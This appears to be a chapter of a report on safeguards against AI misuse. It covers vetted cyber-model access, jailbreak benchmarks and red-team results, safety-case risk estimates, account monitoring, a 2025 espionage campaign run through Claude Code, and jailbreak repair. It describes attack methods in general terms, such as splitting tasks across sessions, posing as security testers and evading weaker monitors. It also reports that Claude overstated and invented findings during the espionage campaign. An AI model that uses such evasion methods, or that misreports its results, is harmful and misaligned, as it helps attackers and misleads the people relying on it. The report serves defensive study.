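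In its April plan, OpenAI accepts the need for a head start but opposes limiting these models to a very small number of partners. It argues that criminals will use whatever tools they can get, including less advanced models, and that national security depends on thousands of organizations that a short list would leave out. Anthropic answered that wider access had to wait for better safeguards. The two companies' approaches have since moved closer together. Anthropic now accepts applications, while OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of its own. According to Shao, Google's Fairwind Program also gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cybersecurity restrictions.

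#### Small organizations

Early access has gone largely to big companies. The partners that received GPT-5.6-Cyber included Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, according to The Hacker News (2026). A rural hospital or a water utility may face the same attackers but lack the staff to apply for access or use the model.

OpenAI says it can reach small organizations through large security companies, each of which can protect thousands of customers. In June it began letting approved security vendors use its models in the services they sell, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. OpenAI also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and offers these projects free security scans.

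These measures answer the objection fairly well for hospitals that mainly want protection. They are less helpful to independent researchers and small security firms, who may have to compete with companies that got the best models months earlier. But OpenAI admits individuals to both Daybreak tiers, which helps if its reviews are quick and fair.

#### Privacy

Vetted users have to give up some privacy, and their work can be unusually sensitive. For example, a record of a security test may describe an unfixed flaw in a client's network. About a week before GPT-6 Cyber's launch, OpenAI began telling members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", including safeguards against misuse, even if members had opted out of sharing. Some users were angry because they feared their work would train a product that competed with their own businesses.

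Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that users could still opt out of having their data used for training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. That is a reasonable purpose, since a developer that has removed its filters needs some other way to notice an attack. But the original message was broad enough to include ordinary model improvement, and users have little way to check how the company uses the data. A written limit on its use, preferably with an outside audit, would be more convincing than a clarification to the press.

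#### Company discretion

A private company decides who counts as a trustworthy defender, and it may also be selling that person a product or competing with their employer. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to sell more to businesses. OpenAI's published criteria leave a lot to judgment, including how much an applicant's work protects other people. A mistaken rejection could shut a legitimate researcher out of tools that competitors already use.

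The developer can reply that it is best placed to see how people use its models and that it needs to act quickly when an account looks compromised. OpenAI also wants governments to help decide which sectors and uses should have priority. Neither point requires the developer's decision to be final. It could suspend an account immediately, give reasons afterward, and let the account holder appeal to someone outside the sales and product teams.

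### Why these controls end when people download the model

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't use logins or accounts to control access to it, and the owner of the computer sets any limits on speed and tools. The developer can ask for a name before the download, but anyone who receives the files can pass them on. The developer can also forbid harmful uses in the license, which may influence a company with a reputation to protect but is unlikely to stop a criminal.

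Open-weight developers therefore have to make the important decisions before release. They can filter the training data, publish screening tools, and test a version of the model that never refuses. If the test results are worrying, a developer can keep its strongest model on its own servers and release a weaker one. It can also offer the model online first and publish the weights later, which gives it time to learn from real use. Unlike with other staged releases, however, the developer can't reverse the last stage.

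Companies that run open-weight models for customers can apply their own identity checks and rate limits, but a customer who fails the checks can still rent or buy suitable hardware and run the model privately. In its April plan, OpenAI expects open alternatives to keep improving and advanced cyber capabilities to spread worldwide. How long a head start vetted programs give defenders therefore depends partly on when someone releases an open-weight model of similar ability.

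## How well safeguards hold under attack

Developers cannot tell how hard a product is to misuse just from how often its model refuses harmful requests, how many its classifiers catch and how hard it is to open a false account. An attacker faces all these safeguards together and needs only one way past them. Developers therefore attack the whole system as well as its parts, and several outside organizations now publish comparisons of rival products.

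### Testing the parts, then the whole

Testing each safeguard alone makes faults easier to trace. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring what share of a classifier's flags are correct and what share of harmful exchanges it catches. But some weaknesses appear only when safeguards work together.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its users, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In certain conditions, the flaws could let an intruder control a user's session and impersonate the user. The center's testers combined conventional software flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. Testing only the model's refusals would probably have missed this problem.

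Developers also repeat old tests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, because a change that fixes one weakness can bring back another.

Each group of testers has its own strengths and limits:

| Testers | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | They know the system's design | They may share its designers' blind spots |
| Hired firms | They have attacked several companies' systems | The developer chooses and pays them |
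| Government institutes | They can get access that the public never has | Developers can decide how much to share |
| Academic researchers | They can pursue questions the company didn't ask | They may have to delay publication until a repair is ready |
| Bug bounty participants | Many people try many approaches | They may keep a discovery that is worth more elsewhere |

Testers often get extra access, which partly makes up for their limited time. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) versions of the model trained only to be helpful. Such access is dangerous, so the developer may have to vet the testers more thoroughly.

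In a bug bounty, the developer sets the rewards in advance, defines which weaknesses qualify and checks each submission. This brings in people the company would never have hired, but a month with few reports is hard to interpret. The safeguards may be strong, the reward may be too small, or someone may have found a jailbreak and not reported it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies.

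### Why two layers may be little better than one

As noted earlier, two safeguards that each miss 10 percent of attempts let through 1 percent only if their failures are independent. The general rule is:

share that gets through = share the first layer misses × share of *those* that the second layer also misses

The second number tends to be high because the more skilled attackers beat both layers. Suppose that of 1,000 attempts, 900 are simple and 100 are skilled, and that each layer misses 2 percent of the simple attempts and 82 percent of the skilled ones.

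| Attempts | Number | Missed by each layer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 900 | 18 | 0.4 |
| Skilled | 100 | 82 | 67 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | about 68 (6.8%) |

In this example, the two layers fail independently within each group. But a developer that multiplied their average miss rates would expect 1 percent of all attempts to get past both layers, when nearly seven times as many do. It would badly overestimate its protection.

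Developers can test a second layer of safeguards by running it on the attempts that beat the first and measuring what it misses. The result holds only for the attacks tested, because an attacker will look for one method that defeats both layers. For example, AISI describes an attacker who talks to a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

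In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares the safeguards on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers attacked each model through its developer's own service, so they had to get past any filters as well as the model's refusals.

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million valid ways. The software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer designed another 500 from the same techniques.

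They aimed the attacks at 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half the requests were technical questions that outside specialists had reviewed, and half were more general questions with an obvious harmful purpose. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds:

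1. They tried each attack on eight requests per subject and kept it for that subject if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and applied the same cutoff.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the subject.

Timm and colleagues called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in one or more subjects.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
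|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expert guidance made universal attacks much more common. About 6 percent of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. For Gemini, the share rose from about 2 to 46 percent. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model. Random and expert-guided attacks mostly succeeded in the same places, so the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new kinds.

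#### What the dollar figures include

The figures of $58 and $278 are for a jailbreak that works in at least one of the five subjects. An attacker interested in a particular subject would pay more. The estimates for chemical threats were $102 for Grok and $307 for Gemini, and those for cyber threats were $206 for Grok and $581 for Gemini.

For these estimates by subject, the researchers assumed a thrifty attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest about 100 times to confirm they are reliable. The cost depends on the price of each query, the number of combinations tried and the number of queries used on each. The estimate also adjusts for near-copies, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks. An attacker who skipped the first check would pay about $719 instead of $102 for the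 chemical jailbreak on Grok. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

These costs leave out the work of building FAR.AI's software and collection of techniques, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. An amateur who copies a working jailbreak from a forum might spend much less.

#### How grading errors affect the counts

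AI graders scored the responses, and FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of them by hand. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of harmless responses but missed 23.6 percent of successful attacks. These misses make the 75 percent cutoff stricter than it looks. If they were spread evenly across attacks, an attack would have to work about 98 percent of the time to score 75 percent.

Grading errors affect biology most because the graders missed a third of the successful attacks there. An attack that worked every time would score about 67 percent on average, too low to qualify as a universal jailbreak. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, including Grok and Gemini. Grading errors could be part of the reason but can't be all of it, since the same test confirmed ten biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

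The hand-checked sample also included no successful attacks on Claude or GPT models, as all 200 of the checked responses from those models were harmless, so the check could not measure how often the graders would miss one.

### What zero successes can show

If 0.3 percent of all the combinations worked against a model, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no working ones about 5 percent of the time. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the true share is below 0.3 percent. But there are 100 million combinations, so nearly 300,000 working ones could remain. The 500 expert-guided attacks add useful evidence because they were much more likely to work on the weaker models, though one person's choices are not a random sample.

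FAR.AI estimates a minimum cost of attack for each model and subject where it found no universal jailbreak. If one exists, the researchers are 95 percent confident that someone using their method would spend at least $14,200 to find it. The minimum is the same for Claude Fable 5 in every subject and for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it reflects the size of the test and can't show which of the models that passed is stronger.

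A system can also give harmful answers even when testers find no universal jailbreak. An attack that got detailed help with half the requests on a subject would count as a failed attack here, but it could be enough for someone who needed only one of those answers.

The largest gap in the test is its exclusion of adaptive attacks, in which software uses each reply to adjust the next attempt. FAR.AI left them out because running a separate search for every request and model would have been too expensive. These attacks matter most for well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals. Claude resisted most of the attacks, including nearly all those that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive,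 and some of these worked on Opus 4.8, for which FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak.

The two results are compatible, since the Italian researchers counted success on individual goals and FAR.AI required one method to work on most of a subject. They show how much the choice of attacks can affect a test's result. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard that a model can meet without being secure. Failing it is more informative than passing, because Grok and Gemini did not block low-effort attacks that two competitors stopped.

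### Other comparisons from late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In its mid-November tests, attempts to get help from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4 percent of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7 and 6.2 percent. These results don't show that either company's safeguards have weakened since FAR.AI's test, because the models, requests and attacks differ.

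Gray Swan also runs public contests and uses them to collect attacks for its tests. Between November 16 and 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8 percent of attempts. The break rate ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model. If every message had the same 2.8 percent chance of success, someone who sent 200 would almost certainly have broken one. Some participants probably sent only a few messages, but the small share who succeeded suggests that skill varied a great deal, so the average break rate is a poor guide to what the best attackers can do.

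In September, Scale AI tested cyber misuse with 1,849 human-written requests. Oathout and colleagues report that the leading open-weight model gave harmful, usable help for 44 percent of them. Every leading closed model (one whose parameters the developer keeps private) did so for less than 16 percent, and the best two for less than 1 percent. Each attack was a single message, so the test provides little evidence about longer conversations.

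The open-weight figure probably understates the gap, because someone misusing the model can also remove its refusals. The comparison covered only six models, so other open-weight models may be less permissive.

A model could get a perfect score on any of these tests by refusing everything. The Safety Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, also tests harmless requests to prevent this. Its score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index uses four public tests and one that the firm designed to check whether models still refuse when users try common jailbreaks. For now, it focuses on harms that nearly everyone condemns, where the right response is clearest.

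Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models itself without safety filters. This fairly represents what a determined misuser could do with each, but it doesn't account for good filters that a company adds to an open-weight model before offering it to customers.

| Comparison | Attack | What counts as failure | Funding and commercial interests |
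|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 1,500 fixed combinations | One attack works on at least 75% of a subject's requests | Seeks donations |
| Gray Swan's tests | Jailbreaks of one or several messages | A single attempt succeeds | Security company whose attack software Reflection AI used on its own model |
| Gray Swan's contest | Thousands of people competing for prizes | A message gets harmful help | As above |
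| Scale AI | 1,849 single messages | The answer is harmful and specific enough to use | Sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments |
| Artificial Analysis | Harmful requests, some with common jailbreaks, and harmless ones | The model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one | Worked on its list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which make AI models |

None of these interests proves that a result is biased. Gray Swan and Scale AI benefit when customers worry about misuse, but they also need a reputation for accuracy. Gray Swan, Scale AI and Reflection AI also support the risk list behind the Safety Index, so the comparisons are less independent than they appear. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents readers from judging whether the questions are good.

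### How much effort it takes to break successive models

AISI measures how long a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak, which these rankings leave out. By late 2025, AISI had found one for every system it had tested. Under these jailbreaks, the systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The effort needed to break safeguards had risen sharply, however. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on their safeguards against biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method.

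That is real progress in one well-defended area, but *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives less encouraging figures for others. AISI's red team, which Davies leads, needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to get other kinds of harmful help from the same model. Among recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

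More capable models were not much harder to break. In a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to companies' investment in additional training, monitoring and repairs. This agrees with FAR.AI's finding that companies with similarly advanced products had very different safeguards.

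Hours of work are easier to understand than a success rate, but Davies calls them a rough measure. They depend on who is attacking and what that person already knows. The institute's methods have also improved, so a defense that took seven hours to break in 2025 may be stronger than one that took seven hours a year earlier. Automation could reduce the hours needed. In February 2026, AISI announced software that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

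The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team could still bypass safeguards that spring, taking about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Comparing this result with the seven-hour biology test can't show a decline, because the tests covered different subjects and systems.

### Whether a harmful answer proves uplift

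All these tests count answers, but getting from an answer to an attack takes several more steps. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and rarely establish whether someone could use the content or could have done as well with a search engine. A jailbreak that produces a textbook paragraph may therefore count the same as one that solves a problem whose answer nobody could look up.

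The graders in FAR.AI's test checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. AISI adds that a model's compliance with harmful requests may be a poor guide to risk, because a novice might be unable to use even accurate information.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend experiments with at least three conditions. One group of people attempts a task with ordinary tools, including web search. Another attempts it with the AI system as well, and in the third condition the AI works alone. The main result is a ratio:

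uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

If 10 percent of the group without AI succeed and 30 percent of the group with AI do, the uplift is 3. If the AI also succeeds 30 percent of the time when tested alone, the participants may have done little more than pass on its answers.

The ratio can mislead when success is rare. A rise from 1 to 5 percent gives a higher ratio than a rise from 20 to 60 percent, although the second adds ten times as many successes. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the system has given people an entirely new ability. But a group of 20 with no successes is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent, so in a small study, one lucky participant with AI could trigger the warning. The researchers propose making studies large enough to have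 a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. They criticize existing studies, including several by AI companies, for small samples and missing comparison groups.

Researchers can't ask volunteers in these experiments to build a weapon. They have to use safer tasks that require similar skills, and then show that performance on those tasks predicts performance on the dangerous ones. The studies can take months, by which time the developer may have released another model.

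The objection is strongest against headlines that treat every jailbreak as a near-disaster, and weaker as a reason to ignore jailbreaks. In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a language model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though this could partly reflect greater motivation. Still, if a model without safeguards gives real uplift, a jailbreak that recovers most of that model's accuracy probably does too.

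### From test results to residual risk

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for connecting test results to a decision:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders collecting or checking some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
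5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

Developers can present the result as a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. Once the model can, the developer needs a control case, arguing that its safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

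*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical developer. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Specialists write a representative set of dangerous requests, and paid red teamers record how long they take to get each one answered. Graders score the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model gives without safeguards).

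The developer tests account bans separately, because constantly banning the red teamers would waste their time. It tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to open another account. A second red team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

The next step converts hours into risk:

annual risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* hours of work, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. Safeguards reduce it by using up attackers' time. If someone would need 200 hours with an unguarded model to reach a 10 percent chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 100 hours, that person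 now needs 300 hours. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI system.

#### A simplified illustration

Suppose red teamers need 40 hours to find a working jailbreak and lose six accounts along the way, each of which takes 10 hours to replace. The total is 100 hours. Specialists estimate that there will be 100 serious attempts a year and that 5 percent of attackers would persist for 100 hours. They also estimate that the model's full help raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 percentage point. The expected number of additional successful attacks is:

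100 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years

All these numbers are invented. Suppose also that the developer has set a limit of 0.1 a year, so the system passes. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Additional successes a year |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.05 |
| Twice as many attempts | 0.10 |
| The model's help adds 2 percentage points | 0.10 |
| Attackers need only 50 hours, and 15% persist that long | 0.15 |
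| A jailbreak circulates and every attacker can use it | 1.00 |

Doubling any of the three numbers in the multiplication doubles the result, so the most important assumption is the one that could be furthest from the truth. Here, that is the assumption that each attacker has to find a way past the safeguards alone. If one person posts a reliable jailbreak that also avoids bans, the share of attackers who get help rises from 5 to 100 percent and the risk quickly becomes 20 times as high, even if the red team's estimate of 100 hours was accurate.

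The total therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer fixes the jailbreak. It would be about 0.13, above the limit, if the jailbreak circulated for one month in the year, but about 0.07 if the developer stopped it within a week. This calculation treats the danger as immediate, whereas Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts take a long time. In their simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after every safeguard failed, so a developer that could respond within one month had more than enough time. They acknowledge that this defense doesn't work for harms that someone could cause in a few days.

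#### How far to trust the estimate

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Few people have attempted the worst kinds of attack, so specialists have little data for estimating how many will try or how long they will persist. Much of the evidence in the example safety case is simply "expert assessment". Developers can choose pessimistic figures, but doing so for every input may cause false alarms and block useful products.

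The calculation is still useful because people have to state their assumptions to do it. Someone who thinks the developer has underestimated the number of attackers can change that figure and check whether the conclusion still holds. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis and notes that Anthropic published a related document for Claude 4. In that document, the company explained why it considered the remaining risk low enough and listed conditions that had to hold for the safeguards to stay effective.

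## Monitoring after release and how findings lead to fixes

Developers keep looking for misuse after release because an estimate of residual risk can go out of date as soon as someone posts a new jailbreak or misuses a model in an unexpected way. A classifier checks one exchange or conversation as it happens, while account-level monitoring covers weeks or months of use, often across several accounts. Account-level monitoring usually comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can uncover misuse in which each answer looks harmless on its own.

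### What a longer record reveals

Splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts is a common way to avoid refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts in 16 single-user organizations to develop surveillance tools. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work across later, smaller sessions. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow asked for help with price inquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. Each request looked like ordinary office work, but together they formed a plan to get around European trade controls.

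The timing of requests can also reveal their purpose. A group in northern Yemen hid what its guidance software was for by dividing the work among sessions, so a reviewer who saw only one of its programming questions would have learned little. But within hours of test-firing a rocket, the group returned to Claude to find out why the test had apparently failed.

Investigators also look for links between accounts, such as shared network addresses. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian group that was designing a swarm of armed drones, and eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. Many people can also share one account. An unauthorized reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

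Weak evidence of misuse adds up over time. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a developer looks for five kinds of activity, each five times as common among attackers as among other users. An account that shows one of them has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of belonging to an attacker. If the five signs were independent, an account with all of them would have odds of 5^5 to 9,999, or about a 24 percent chance. That would justify a closer look but not a ban. In practice the chance would be lower, because the signs tend to occur together. A professional security tester, for example, does much of what an intruder does and might show all five for legitimate reasons.

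### From a flag to a ban

Developers differ in the details, but an investigation usually goes through these steps:

1. Software flags an exchange or an unusual pattern of use.
2. It groups the flag with others from the same account and from accounts that appear to be linked.
3. Human reviewers read enough of the record to judge what the user was trying to do.
4. The company warns the user, restricts the account or bans it.
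5. It notifies victims, other companies or the police if the case calls for it.
6. It may publish a report.

Investigating a blocked request can reveal problems beyond the request itself. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Anthropic investigated, partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

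Investigators often also need evidence from outside the product. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank in Israel, whose website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts that promoted it. The campaign seems to have reached relatively few people, which OpenAI could not have learned from the accounts alone.

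Some cases call for a milder response than a ban. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT can now end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several conversations end this way. A pause is easier to reverse than a ban if the user turns out to have been writing fiction.

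OpenAI also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline. Without one, readers can't tell whether misuse rose, detection improved or OpenAI became more willing to make referrals. The number also doesn't show how many referrals concerned a real danger. OpenAI plans to start regular reporting in early 2027, which would be more useful if it covered outcomes.

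Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Of these, 67.3 percent had used AI to build tools for attacks, such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary. These figures cover only the accounts Anthropic caught, and attackers who used AI more discreetly may have behaved differently.

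### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

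#### How Anthropic noticed

The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and gave Claude small technical tasks that looked acceptable without the wider context. This worked for a while, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than any person could work by hand. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, a sign that it was analyzing stolen material instead of explaining things to a reader. From patterns like these, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

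#### The response

Over ten days, Anthropic determined the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. Early bans can alert a group that it has been detected, but leaving the accounts open would have given the intruders more time. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data. The company published its report in November, about two months after the discovery.

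Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Earlier detection was the most obvious need, since monitoring had caught the group only after some intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic also started work on better ways to investigate large, distributed operations. It did not disclose how long the group had been active before it was detected, or how well the improved classifiers would have handled the same activity.

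#### What outsiders questioned

Some researchers urged caution about the case because independent validation was limited, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. They had reason to, since Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. The estimate of 80 to 90 percent was also Anthropic's own. It may give too strong an impression of what the AI achieved, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

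Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check because it includes technical traces for several cases, and Microsoft had already described one Russian group's method in July. The bans stopped one group's use of Claude, but Anthropic reports that the method it documented in 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and that free software now reproduces much of it.

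### When banned users come back

The operator of the platform for virologists regained access to Claude within days of the ban, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. The operator also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would probably refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic's safeguards limited what these users got from Claude, but some of the risk moved to other companies' products.

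Stolen access causes a different problem, because the developer's records link the activity to a legitimate customer, who may have passed every identity check. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, which works much like a password. Criminals associated with ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Banning the key's rightful owner would punish a victim, so a better response is to cancel the key and warn the customer, but the developer first has to notice that the account's activity is unusual for that customer.

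Resold access is part of a wider rise in attacks. In September 2026, software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, but cyberattacks had not increased comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). By November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to automated hacking software, much of it designed for red teaming, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

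Developers can't monitor an open model running on an attacker's own computer, and resellers may return after losing their accounts. But the NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their tools were noisy enough to detect easily, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It warned that future tools might be quieter.

### Repairing a newly reported jailbreak

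Monitoring and bug bounties also uncover jailbreaks, which need a technical fix as well as action against accounts. For example, a researcher might tell a developer about a fictional setting that gets its chatbot to write attack code.

Staff first try to reproduce the problem by running the reported attack 50 times on the released system, with the same model version and settings. They get harmful code 20 times. They also check which safeguards failed. In this case, the model failed to refuse, and the output classifier scored the code just below the blocking threshold. If the developer has kept earlier conversations, staff can search them for other people who used the same method.

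Developers next decide how urgent the repair is. A jailbreak that produces working code on many subjects, requires no skill and has already appeared on a public forum needs attention at once. One that occasionally produces textbook material can wait for a regular update.

Software then writes 1,000 variations of the attack with other settings, languages and targets. Staff reserve 200 for testing and use the other 800 to retrain the classifier, which may take days. They also add suitable refusals to the training data for the model's next version.

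Novelists and security students write requests that resemble this jailbreak, so the fix could cause the system to refuse more harmless requests. Suppose the old classifier wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of harmless exchanges and the new one flags 0.08 percent. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, that means about 3,000 more interruptions daily. Staff might then add more harmless examples to the training data and retrain the classifier.

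The developer then runs the 200 reserved variations. If none works, the true success rate for variations of this kind is probably below 1.5 percent. But because one program generated them all, they may resemble one another more than a real attacker's versions would, so a red teamer should also try to adapt the attack by hand. The developer adds the original attack and a selection of variations to a permanent test set that it runs before each release. It should keep some of these examples out of all training, or a good score may show only that the system has memorized them.

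#### The Rapid Response experiment

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a developer can learn from a single example of a jailbreak. The researchers used six known kinds of attack on three language models, each with a classifier that screened requests. For each kind of attack, another language model tried 1,000 times to adapt the example to other harmful goals. The researchers then compared five defenses that used the resulting examples.

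The most effective defense retrained the classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests. After the researchers supplied one example of each kind of attack, it reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6 percent, and that of variants the classifier had not been trained on by 93.6 percent. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was about 12 percent when the classifier was trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3 percent when it was also trained on the full set of imitations.

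A simpler defense used a language model to write text patterns for software to block. It also reduced the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but it was much weaker against variants of those attacks, as fixed rules tend to be.

The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. Its harmless training examples came from the same public collection as the requests the researchers used to measure refusals, so it had learned what those requests tended to look like. This probably explains part of the good result.

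Real repairs are also harder than those in the experiment. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could identify jailbreaks after they succeeded. They also prepared their variants in advance, so no attacker studied the repaired system and adapted to it. They acknowledge that a fast repair is not enough when a single answer could cause great harm. A fast repair is more useful against misuse that requires long work with the model, because the developer has time to interrupt it.

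Anthropic later used a similar principle to update its constitutional classifiers, but the method works only when there is a recognizable kind of harmful exchange to imitate. Each of the espionage group's tasks looked legitimate on its own, so a classifier trained to block more tasks like them would also have blocked many honest security testers.

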